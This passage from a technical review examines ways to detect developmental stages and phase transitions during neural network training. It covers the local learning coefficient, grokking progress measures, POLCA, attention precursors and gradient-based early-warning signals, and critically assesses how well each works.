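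The tolerance also affects only these incomplete pauses. In each of the two runs, two of the four boundaries separate stages in which the LLC moves in the same direction, so half of the boundaries depend on the tolerance.

Training the language model took about 6 hours on one graphics processor, while estimating the LLC took about 200. For repeat runs, the team used fewer chains, which cut the estimation time to about 2 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, still longer than the 1.5 hours of training.

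### The language model

This transformer had two layers of eight attention heads and nothing else between its input and output except normalisation. It made a single pass through about 5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. The procedure found five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
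| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

To check the first stage, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each pair of consecutive tokens appeared in the training data and compared these bigram frequencies with the model's predictions. The match was closest around step 900, when the model's score was only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible. Until then, the model had mostly learned which tokens tend to follow which.

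Two things changed around step 900. The model has a learned embedding for each position in the text, and before then, setting these embeddings to zero made a negligible difference to its predictions at all 13 positions the team tested. Afterwards it made the predictions worse. The model also improved sharply on common sequences of three or four tokens, such as "Linux" and "Python", which its small vocabulary splits into pieces. Any model that learns to use context will get better at such sequences, so the team compared them with ordinary text by dividing the model's loss at the same position in ordinary text by its loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences. The ratio rose, which means the model improved more on these sequences than on ordinary text.

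For the later stages, they measured the heads on random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had done. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token from step 6,500. Two second-layer heads began behaving as induction heads after step 8,500, and the model's gain from context, again measured between the 50th and 500th tokens, grew at the same time. This order fits the mechanism, since an induction head depends on information from a previous-token head.

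One part of the circuit began changing long before the attention patterns did. A composition score measures how strongly one head's output feeds into the keys of a later head. For the two future induction heads, this score began to rise near step 900, thousands of steps before they worked as induction heads. At first they composed with first-layer heads in general. Later, the links to the previous-token heads persisted while the others weakened. Someone looking at step 1,000 would have seen heads beginning to compose but would have had trouble predicting what they would do. The team could pick out the right pairs because they had the finished model.

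They also trained a one-layer version of the model, which reached the bigram stage, started using position and began learning short sequences at step 900, just as the two-layer model did. However, its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 was its second stage boundary, not its first as in the two-layer model. The team did not investigate why. The same change in behaviour can therefore accompany different changes in the LLC.

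In the two-layer model, the LLC fell just before the induction heads formed. It also fell in the one-layer model, though an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form an induction circuit, so treating the fall as a warning of induction heads would have produced a false alarm there. In both models the fall preceded a visible bump in the loss curve. A falling LLC may therefore indicate that some change is coming without identifying it, although two runs are too few to establish even that.

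### The regression transformer

The second network had two layers with four heads each and 51,717 parameters. Each prompt contained up to eight examples of a linear function with four-dimensional inputs, with random noise added to the outputs. Training lasted 500,000 steps, always on new prompts. The loss was the average squared error.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
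|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples in the prompt |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many internal weights shrink to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

The weights of the hidden function average zero across prompts, so a network that ignores the examples does best by always predicting zero. The regression transformer came close to doing this at the end of the first stage. Its average squared prediction fell to about 0.1, less than the variance of the noise in the data, and reached its minimum slightly after the stage ended.

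The network learned to use the examples during the second stage, which accounts for more than 80% of the total fall in loss. In this stage, it at first improved on the early examples in a prompt while getting worse on the later ones. At around step 23,000, its gain from examples beyond the fourth stopped growing, although it kept improving on the earlier ones for the rest of the run. Its response to inputs of unusual size also changed direction more than once. The LLC procedure marked none of these changes as a boundary, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that both this stage and the next may contain smaller stages.

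From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the loss fell by only 0.12, while the LLC fell by about a third of its earlier gain. The network kept improving on typical prompts but got worse when the inputs had more than about three times the usual variance. A monitor of the average loss alone would have shown slow, steady progress.

The LLC may have fallen because the network stopped using many of its internal dimensions. Before its main computations, a transformer applies layer normalisation, which rescales the activations and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. Internal measurements showed that many of the weights in the last layer normalisation shrank to zero during these stages, so the prediction came to depend on only a few of the network's 64 internal dimensions. The shrinkage later spread to earlier layers. Once a dimension has a weight of zero, the parameters applied to it hardly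 affect the output, and by the rule for unused parameters each can reduce the LLC by up to 1/2. The total fall of 56.4 units would correspond to about 113 fully used parameters becoming irrelevant.

Other parts of the network simplified at about the same time. Its embeddings of inputs and positions came to occupy fewer dimensions, and some attention heads came to attend to fixed positions regardless of content. Some of this began before step 40,000, while the LLC was still rising, so it doesn't coincide exactly with the stage boundary. The training used no weight decay or other explicit penalty on complexity, so the simplification wasn't caused by one.

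The learning rate may also have contributed. It rose steadily until step 250,000 and then fell, and Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates were associated with lower LLC estimates in their image-classifier experiments. Repeating the run at a constant learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

In the last stage, the LLC changes by less than 4.2, the average standard deviation across sampling seeds, so the change may be noise. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the network during that stage, or in the language model during its last stage.

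### Repeat runs and other measures

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model with five seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the data. All five language models went through the first four stages. In three of them, the procedure split the rest of training into two more stages, but the team draws no conclusions from this because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training. The regression transformers showed the same five stages every time, with little variation.

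This is particularly useful evidence for the third stage of the language model, in which the LLC fell by only 1.57. A drop that small in a single run could easily be an accident. That is less likely if the drop recurs with different starting parameters and data order, though an error built into the sampling method could recur too. The repeats kept the architecture, the type of data and the training settings the same. Hoogland and colleagues don't expect every transformer to go through these stages, and they suspect that the small vocabulary made the first pause in the language model's LLC more prominent.

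In the regression run, the loss curve alone clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, and the LLC adds the two later ones. The language model's boundaries are harder to see in its loss. Someone with a limited budget could reasonably start with the loss curve, which requires no extra computation, and save LLC estimates for periods when the loss is nearly flat.

The Hessian's curvature measures showed only one of the regression transformer's four boundaries, but they may have detected a real change that the LLC procedure missed. They began to fall at around step 20,000 and to rise again at around step 120,000. The first turning point is close to step 23,000, when the network stopped improving its use of the later examples in each prompt. A fair comparison would need a list of changes identified without either measure, and a count of how many each one detected.

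### A network with known solutions

We usually don't know which solutions a transformer passes through during training, so it is hard to check an LLC curve in detail. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* avoids this problem by studying a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network is trained to compress six features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Only one feature is active at a time. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in the important solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

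In the pentagon solution, the network represents five of the features and ignores the sixth. In the hexagon it represents all six. The exact values are:

| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Counting parameters explains why the pentagon and the hexagon have different LLCs. The network has 18 parameters, but rotating the arrangement of arrows doesn't change its output, which leaves 17 directions that matter. The hexagon's LLC is half of that, 8.5. In the plain pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary without affecting the loss, which reduces the count to 14 and the LLC to 7.

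For a Bayesian learner, the free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 training examples. Sampling the posterior at different dataset sizes, with ten datasets of each size, showed the switch between 600 and 700 examples. The formula can therefore predict when a change will occur if the competing solutions and their properties are already known.

Ordinary training produced a different sequence. The networks trained on 1,000 examples and started near a square solution with a high loss, so that they would be likely to pass through several others. The loss stayed nearly flat at the values of known solutions and then dropped, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop. The pattern also appeared in 400 runs that started from samples of the Bayesian posterior. But none of the training runs made the Bayesian learner's switch from pentagon to hexagon, perhaps because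 gradient descent could not easily get from one to the other. Correctly predicting the switch in the Bayesian learner therefore did not show whether it would happen in training.

Two details limit how far this pattern could be used for monitoring with the LLC. The estimates for some of the most degenerate solutions were negative, so only their order was meaningful. The modified pentagon and the hexagon also have the same LLC, although the hexagon's loss is 22% lower, so a network that moved from one to the other would end with the same LLC it started with.

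### A general method that gives way to memorisation

The regression transformer above was trained on a new linear function in every prompt. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, instead drew the functions from a fixed set, which gives a network two ways to solve the problem. It can use ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimated weights slightly towards zero and works for any function. Or it can memorise the functions in the set and work out which best fits the examples, which gives better predictions on the training data but fails on new functions.

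The team trained transformers of 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps each, on sets of 1 to 32,768 functions and on one unlimited supply, and tested them all on new functions. With 16 to 128 training functions, the transformers first came close to ridge regression and then moved towards memorisation, so their error on new functions fell and then rose. The error was lowest at about step 2,600 for 16 functions and step 14,700 for 128. Transformers trained on at least 362 functions stayed close to ridge regression until the end of training, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between.

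Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. With very few functions, memorisation is simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network learns it directly. With more functions, the memorised solution becomes more complex and its advantage in accuracy shrinks. The network then uses ridge regression until, with further training, the small gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. With enough functions, the gain is so small that training ends before the network switches to memorisation.

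They tested part of this account by measuring the LLCs of the finished networks. Among networks that had memorised their functions, the LLC rose with the size of the set, and it passed that of the ridge solution at around the sizes where the temporary general method first appeared. The results only partly matched the account. The LLC unexpectedly stopped rising for sets of more than 32 functions, and the sampling chains had not fully converged for the networks with the smallest sets. The theory also predicts that every network with a finite set should eventually memorise it, but the networks with large sets showed no sign of doing so.

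How the LLC changed during training matters more for monitoring. For some of the smaller sets of functions in the middle range, it spiked at about the time the network began to lose the general method. For larger sets, the spike was weaker or absent, although those networks also lost the method and the runs differed only in the number of functions. In all the networks, the LLC also fell broadly late in training, much as it did in the earlier regression transformer, and Carroll and colleagues think this fall may have hidden the smaller change.

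Testing on new functions detected the change more directly, but the team had to know which functions to test. They also tried a method that didn't require this knowledge. They recorded the predictions of all the networks on the same 512 prompts and used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset. The second main direction largely separated ridge regression from memorisation, although the team hadn't given the method either solution. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and Carroll and colleagues warn that even a random walk can produce smooth curves with apparent turning points in this kind of plot. They trusted the result because it agreed with the errors on new functions.

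### Why a falling LLC is hard to explain

In the simplest version of the Bayesian theory, a learner moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. The toy autoencoder did this, but both transformers that Hoogland and colleagues studied had stages in which the loss and the LLC fell together.

The free energy formula shows why this is awkward. If a learner moves from solution A to solution B, the difference in their free energies is approximately

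$$F_B - F_A = n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

When B has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, both terms are negative for any number of examples above one. An ideal Bayesian learner would therefore prefer B from the start and never switch from A to B. If the two losses are equal, it would likewise prefer the solution with the lower LLC from the start.

One way to solve the problem is to include the smaller terms that this formula leaves out. Suppose B has the same loss as A and an LLC that is 10 lower, but starts with a disadvantage of 80 units because it occupies very little of the parameter space that the learner initially considers likely. The learner will prefer B once 10 log *n* exceeds 80, which happens at about 3,000 examples. Carroll and colleagues mention this possibility for grokking, where a network moves from memorisation to a simpler general solution.

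Unlike Bayesian inference, gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may find a complicated solution first and simplify it later, even though the simpler one was better all along. Hoogland and colleagues consider a full theoretical account of the stages of training an open problem.

A more detailed example of such simplification comes from a one-layer attention-only transformer that learns to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. When the model has two heads, its LLC peaks and begins to fall at around step 1,000. At the peak, both heads handle many of the same numbers. As the LLC falls, the heads divide the numbers between them, each handling several continuous ranges. This arrangement seems simpler because each head handles fewer numbers.

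Variations on the task make that explanation less certain. Even with only one head, the model's LLC still falls at around step 1,000, though by less, and long after the model has learned to sort perfectly at about step 100. When the training data contain errors, the two heads take on opposite roles but the LLC doesn't fall at all. In the standard two-head model, the attention patterns become much sharper long after the LLC has levelled off, and the size of the fall doesn't show how much the heads have specialised. In a similar transformer that learns to compute running totals, the LLC only rises and then levels off.

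A monitoring alarm should therefore respond to both rises and falls in the LLC. An alarm set to detect only rises, on the assumption that new abilities always raise the LLC, would have missed the period when the regression transformer was getting worse on large inputs.

### Coincidence, cause and advance notice

Hoogland and colleagues stated in the title of an early version of their paper that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. The final title only joins the two with "and", which fits the evidence better. They found that the stages roughly coincided with changes in structure and behaviour, and they leave establishing a causal link to future work.

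Even the coincidence should be interpreted cautiously, because the team divided the runs first and then searched for something that changed in each stage. So much changes in a network during training that a long enough search would probably find something in any period. The team reported finding nothing in the final stage of either run, which counts in their favour. The close match at step 900 in the language model is also hard to dismiss, because several independent measurements changed together there. A stronger test would fix the list of measurements beforehand and check whether they change near LLC boundaries more often than near randomly placed ones.

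Testing for a cause would require intervening in the training. If someone prevented the normalisation weights in the regression transformer from shrinking and the LLC still fell, the shrinkage could not be the main explanation. Carroll and colleagues propose this intervention, but to find out whether the switch to memorisation would then show up more clearly in the LLC.

The procedure also gives no advance notice as it stands. To recognise a pause, an analyst needs estimates from after it, both to fit the smooth curve and to confirm that the slope reached a minimum. In the language model, the boundary at step 6,500 came 2,000 steps before the induction heads began to form, which in principle gives a lead time of 4% of the run, or about 200 million tokens. But the LLC fell by only 1.57 over those 2,000 steps, so much of the time might have passed before anyone could tell the fall from noise.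 The analyst would also need to know that this particular fall precedes induction heads, because the LLC also fell in the one-layer model and no induction heads followed.

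## Other signals that a transition is under way

Estimating the LLC took longer than training in the runs that Hoogland and colleagues studied, and the resulting curve didn't show what had changed. Someone monitoring a run could log several other quantities instead of the LLC or alongside it. These differ in how much compute they need, how much the analyst has to know beforehand, and whether they change before a new ability appears or only when it does.

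### Loss curves, test scores and generated text

The cheapest signal is the training loss. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, give a simple formula for finding the sharpest bend in a curve *f*:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

At each step *t*, the formula subtracts the change over the previous Δ steps from the change over the next Δ steps, then picks the step where the difference is largest. This locates the start of a sudden rise, for example in a test score. For a loss, one has to reverse the sign, because otherwise the formula picks the point where a drop levels off. Like the LLC procedure, it needs measurements from after the change. It always picks a step, even on a smooth curve, so a live alarm would need to set a minimum difference.

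The same formula works on the score for a particular ability, such as grammar or addition. Running a test at every checkpoint usually takes little compute compared with training, but someone must first think of the ability and write the test. A score can't give advance warning of the ability it measures, though it may give warning of another ability that builds on it.

The text a model generates can also show a change. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer of 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text. Around epoch 250 of 600, the average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to about 2.5 characters, and the number of distinct incorrect words peaked and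 then collapsed. The loss curves showed nothing unusual. This happened with all five random seeds.

Hong and Hong's main statistic is harder to interpret. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and divided the variance of the count by its mean. Rare, independent events give a ratio of 1, and more regular ones give a lower ratio. During the transition, the ratio for correct words fell below 1 while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. They take this as a sign that the output had reorganised. But each window holds only 21 words, so if each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for incorrect ones. The rising share of correct words would produce both changes by itself, and a monitor could log that share instead.

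### Abrupt learning hidden in a smooth average

An average can look smooth even if everything in it changes abruptly, as long as the changes happen at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for such changes with a method called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

The simplest approach would be to record the loss on each token separately and group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes. This works poorly when one token depends on several skills that the model learns at different times. POLCA therefore also divides each token's improvement among different directions in parameter space. Between two checkpoints, the contribution of a direction *b* to the change in loss on token *x* is approximately

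$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;w_t)\rangle\;\langle b,\,w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along *b*, and the second is how far the parameters moved along *b*. The full method also corrects for curvature, but this makes little difference in practice. Adding up these contributions gives one curve for each token and direction. A clustering program then groups tokens with similar curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues use the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, which they compute from the Hessian at regular intervals during training.

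They tested POLCA on a transformer of about 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position but did not find the skill of carrying a 1. In the group with the most carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, which is barely above chance, since 45% of random sums carry into the tens place and 49.5% into the hundreds. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry.

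For 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the sharpest bend came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves had such a late bend. When Kangaslahti and colleagues replaced the chosen directions with random ones, the share fell to 3%, although carries still made up 90% of the best group. The choice of direction seems to matter more for dating a change than for finding the tokens that share a skill. The count of late bends relies on the same bend formula, though, so it doesn't show how sharp those bends were.

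They applied the method to English text with a 40-million-parameter model. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Nobody had to specify these skills beforehand, but a person had to look through the groups and name them.

POLCA needs Hessian directions and very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment), which the team names as the main obstacles to using it on larger models. The published version also works only after the run is over, because it needs the last checkpoint to filter its results. It discards directions that raised the average loss between the first and last checkpoints, then discards the tokens whose loss a remaining direction raised. The second step removed almost half of the tokens per direction in the addition experiment.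 A live version would need another way to separate learning from oscillation.

### Progress measures for modular addition

Progress measures track how much of a known mechanism has formed, so they require much more knowledge beforehand. The best-known example is from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113.

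There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them, with weight decay. It soon got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on the others remained low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. By examining the weights and activations, the team found that the finished network does addition by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts each input *a* into the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. This places the 113 numbers around a circle.
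2. It combines the two inputs using trigonometric identities such as cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)).
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for several values of *k* and adds up the results to get the score for *c*.

The network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong answers. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five values count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

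Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by altering the network. They split its output scores into waves of different frequencies (a Fourier transform) and kept only the waves the algorithm uses. The loss fell by 70%, so the other waves had been slightly hurting performance. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably.

These alterations became the two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, and it falls as the general algorithm becomes able to do the task without help. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing the key frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm. Together they divide training into three phases:

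| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Nearly flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network gradually replaces memorised answers with the algorithm, but the remaining memorisation still interferes with its answers to unseen sums. Weight decay then removes this memorisation, because the algorithm can fit the training data with smaller weights. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore comes from the cleanup, after the network has already learned the algorithm. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, these networks did not grok.

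In this run, the excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the jump. But to compute it, the team needed the key frequencies, which they took from the finished network. Someone who already knew the algorithm could track all 56 possible frequencies in a new run and see which ones grew. That would show the circuit forming, but not when the jump would come, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict this. They also say that the analysis took a lot of manual work and applies only to small networks on this task.

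Two less specific measurements from the same run were less useful as early signs. The first, how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, requires knowing that frequencies matter but not which ones. It increased sharply only during cleanup. The second, the sum of the squared weights, requires no knowledge of the mechanism. It fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, notes that the size of the weights usually shifts at or after the jump. In this run the slow decline began before the jump, but someone who didn't expect grokking would have had little reason to notice it.

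### The learning coefficient in grokking

The LLC might offer a way to study grokking without first working out the algorithm the network learns. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether free energy, which combines the loss and the LLC, is related to how long a network takes to generalise after memorising its training data. The idea comes from chemistry, where the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on its activation energy.

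Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums. The training took more than seven days of computing, and only 168 of the networks grokked. For these, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC once before and once after the jump, calculated the change in free energy, and compared it with the logarithm of the waiting time. The fitted line sloped downwards, which Lakkapragada considers consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was weak. The direction is also hard to interpret, because the paper's formula implies an upward slope if its temperature constant is positive. Lakkapragada also describes the change in free energy as negative, although the paper defines it so that a fall is positive.

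The analogy with chemistry also has a problem, because the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the start and the end, not on the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work.

A second experiment used 60 toy autoencoders that each pass through several transitions. This time the line sloped upwards, but it sloped downwards when Lakkapragada used a cruder method, without smoothing, to find the drops in the loss. Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. When transitions are dated from a loss curve, the choice of detection method can reverse the finding.

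The same paper gives some reason to doubt the LLC estimates. For polynomials, the estimates were lower than theory predicts. A likelier explanation than the paper's is that the highest powers barely affect the loss when inputs are small, and the sampler undercounts such weak directions. Lakkapragada attributes the low estimates to restricting the inputs to a short interval, which supposedly lets different polynomials give the same outputs, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients.

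The grokking experiment has only two LLC measurements per run, so it can't show whether the LLC starts to change before the jump. Its main analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that never grokked. Measuring the LLC throughout all 500 runs would show whether any early change is specific to the runs that go on to generalise.

### Internal structure that comes before an ability

Researchers can sometimes look for a precursor without understanding the whole mechanism. Chen and colleagues did this with BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in words hidden from a text. In a trained BERT, some attention heads link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. The team measured how well these links matched the correct grammatical analysis of 1,000 newspaper documents. They measured grammatical ability separately, by checking whether the model gave a higher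 probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs where only one was grammatical.

The attention structure formed abruptly, as the loss began a steep drop between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. The structure then stopped improving while the loss continued to fall, and the score on the sentence pairs began to rise sharply only afterwards. The order was the same in all three seeds. A general measure of complexity, based on the number of dimensions the model's internal representations occupy, fell steeply just before the structure formed, then rose until the grammatical ability appeared.

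Chen and colleagues tested whether the ability depends on the structure by training more models with a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67% on the sentence pairs, compared with 74% for ordinary ones, and neither of the two abrupt changes clearly occurred. This is better evidence than the order of events alone, because it shows that preventing the precursor also harms the ability. But guessing would give 50%, so the models still learned a good deal of grammar without the usual structure.

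Strengthening the structure didn't improve ability either. Models rewarded for attending to related words throughout training also scored 74%, and their loss was much worse than normal, 2.39 compared with 1.77. The strength of the structure also didn't predict ability across ordinary runs with different seeds. A monitor could therefore treat the appearance of this structure as a sign that grammatical ability may follow, but it couldn't use the structure's strength to predict how good that ability will be.

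A precursor can also form while the relevant loss is flat. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters (excluding embeddings) on short biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned how common each attribute value was, which brought its loss on these facts to the lowest possible without knowing anything about individuals. The loss then stayed flat for a long period before the model began to learn which facts belonged to whom.

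Zucchet and colleagues suspected that during this plateau the model was learning which earlier tokens to attend to. To recall a person's birthplace, it has to move information from the name to the position where it predicts the birthplace. They tested this by training new models from scratch while replacing their attention patterns with those of a checkpoint saved during an earlier run. The new models learned faster when the checkpoint came from later in the plateau, and they had no plateau when it came from after the plateau.

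The test requires a new training run for every checkpoint examined, so it's not practical for monitoring. But Zucchet and colleagues also measured how much attention the model pays to the name when predicting an attribute, which takes only an ordinary pass through the model. This attention dipped early in training, when the model focused on the type of attribute, and then rose throughout the plateau. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse for learning than those of an untrained model. An alarm would have to ignore the initial dip and respond to the later rise.

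The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data, so someone who had measured it in a few smaller runs could estimate, without looking inside the model, when the plateau in a larger run would end. This works because the experimenter knows exactly how many people there are and how often each appears, which is rarely true of the facts in web text.

### Measuring parts of the model separately

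When researchers don't know which structure to look for, they can apply the LLC to one component at a time. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) does this for the same kind of two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The estimator is the same, except that the sampler changes only the parameters of one attention head.

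The curves for different heads began close together and separated during training. Clustering the heads by the shape of their curves produced groups that matched the types Wang and colleagues had identified by other means. These types included previous-token heads, induction heads, and heads that memorise common sequences of tokens. Among the second-layer heads, those that memorised more sequences generally ended with higher LLCs than those that followed a simple rule, such as induction.

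LLCs can also be measured on different data. The induction heads had higher LLCs on computer code than on general text, which makes sense because code contains many repeated names and phrases. The two heads had almost identical LLCs on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Disabling each head in turn supported this difference, since the head with the higher LLC mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

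Measuring each head separately narrows down where a change is happening, but the model has 16 heads, so this takes 16 sets of sampling chains instead of one. The other problems of LLC estimation remain, and Wang and colleagues are more confident in the order of the values than in the values themselves. The clustering also used curves from all of training. A monitor halfway through a run would have only the first part of each curve and would need other tests to find out what a diverging head was doing.

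Susceptibilities connect components to data more directly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a component as how much its average effect on the loss changes when the training data shift slightly, for example towards legal text. They don't have to retrain the model to find out. For a single token *y* that follows a context *x*, the susceptibility of component *C* is

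$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right]$$

where the covariance is over parameter settings sampled near the checkpoint. Here φ is the rise in the overall loss when only *C* changes, ℓ is the loss on that particular token, and *L* is the overall loss.

Once each component's average is subtracted, the sign of the susceptibility is fairly simple to interpret. If changes to a head that harm the model overall also tend to make a token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict that token. If harmful changes tend to make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably works against predicting it. The samples can come from the same kind of chains as an LLC estimate, but the loss must also be computed on many individual tokens at each sample.

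Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities in a 3-million-parameter model for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then used principal component analysis to look for patterns. The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the finer distinctions lay in the remaining 5% and 1%. The analysis still separated the induction heads from the heads that predict common sequences. A follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), applied the idea to a 14-million-parameter model and found interpretable clusters of tokens, including sentence openings, mathematical notation and code-like syntax.

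The main results in both papers concern trained models. Repeating the measurement at successive checkpoints could show which kinds of text a changing head was starting to respond to, which an LLC curve can't show. But sampling noise might hide such small effects, and the analyst would have to choose which data to test.

### Gradients and the path through parameter space

Some signals come from the training process itself and require no knowledge of the task. One is whether the order of training steps matters. Suppose a network takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, while a copy takes the same steps in reverse order. If the loss is nearly a plain slope, both end up in almost the same place. If the gradients change quickly from one point to the next, they end up apart. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures the distance and divides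 it by the product of the lengths of the two steps:

$$D=\frac{\lVert w_{AB}-w_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\;\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

where η is the step size and *g* is the gradient for each batch. One measurement needs four passes forwards and backwards through the network. Xu takes the median of five, every 100 to 500 steps, which adds between 4% and 20% to the number of passes in training. The alarm goes off when the median exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level. This rule uses only past measurements, so it could run live.

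Xu tested it on two tasks that show grokking. In the first, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised and never went off in the other. In the second, a transformer tracks how deeply nested each position is in a string of parentheses. The alarm came first in all 15 runs in the paper's table, although the number given in the text is 14. Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps.

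The alarm gave little indication of when generalisation would come. In three parenthesis runs with the same learning rate, it went off at step 200, close to the earliest point the rule allows, but the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu fits a formula in which the lead time grows slightly faster than the total time to generalisation. The fit is very close for the command task, but much of that closeness arises because the lead time is the total time minus an alarm step that is usually small. The formula also cannot predict when a network will generalise, because using it requires already knowing that time.

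The signal may also appear when no generalisation follows. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, Xu found that it grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, enough to meet the relative half of the alarm rule. Properly testing the signal as a forecast would require many more runs of this kind.

Xu's interventions suggest that the underlying process does matter. Restricting the network to the main directions of its earlier training path delayed generalisation on both tasks and prevented it in modular arithmetic. Adding noise had less consistent effects. It sped up generalisation on the parenthesis task but had no effect in modular arithmetic. On the command task, the network with added noise generalised at step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in ordinary runs.

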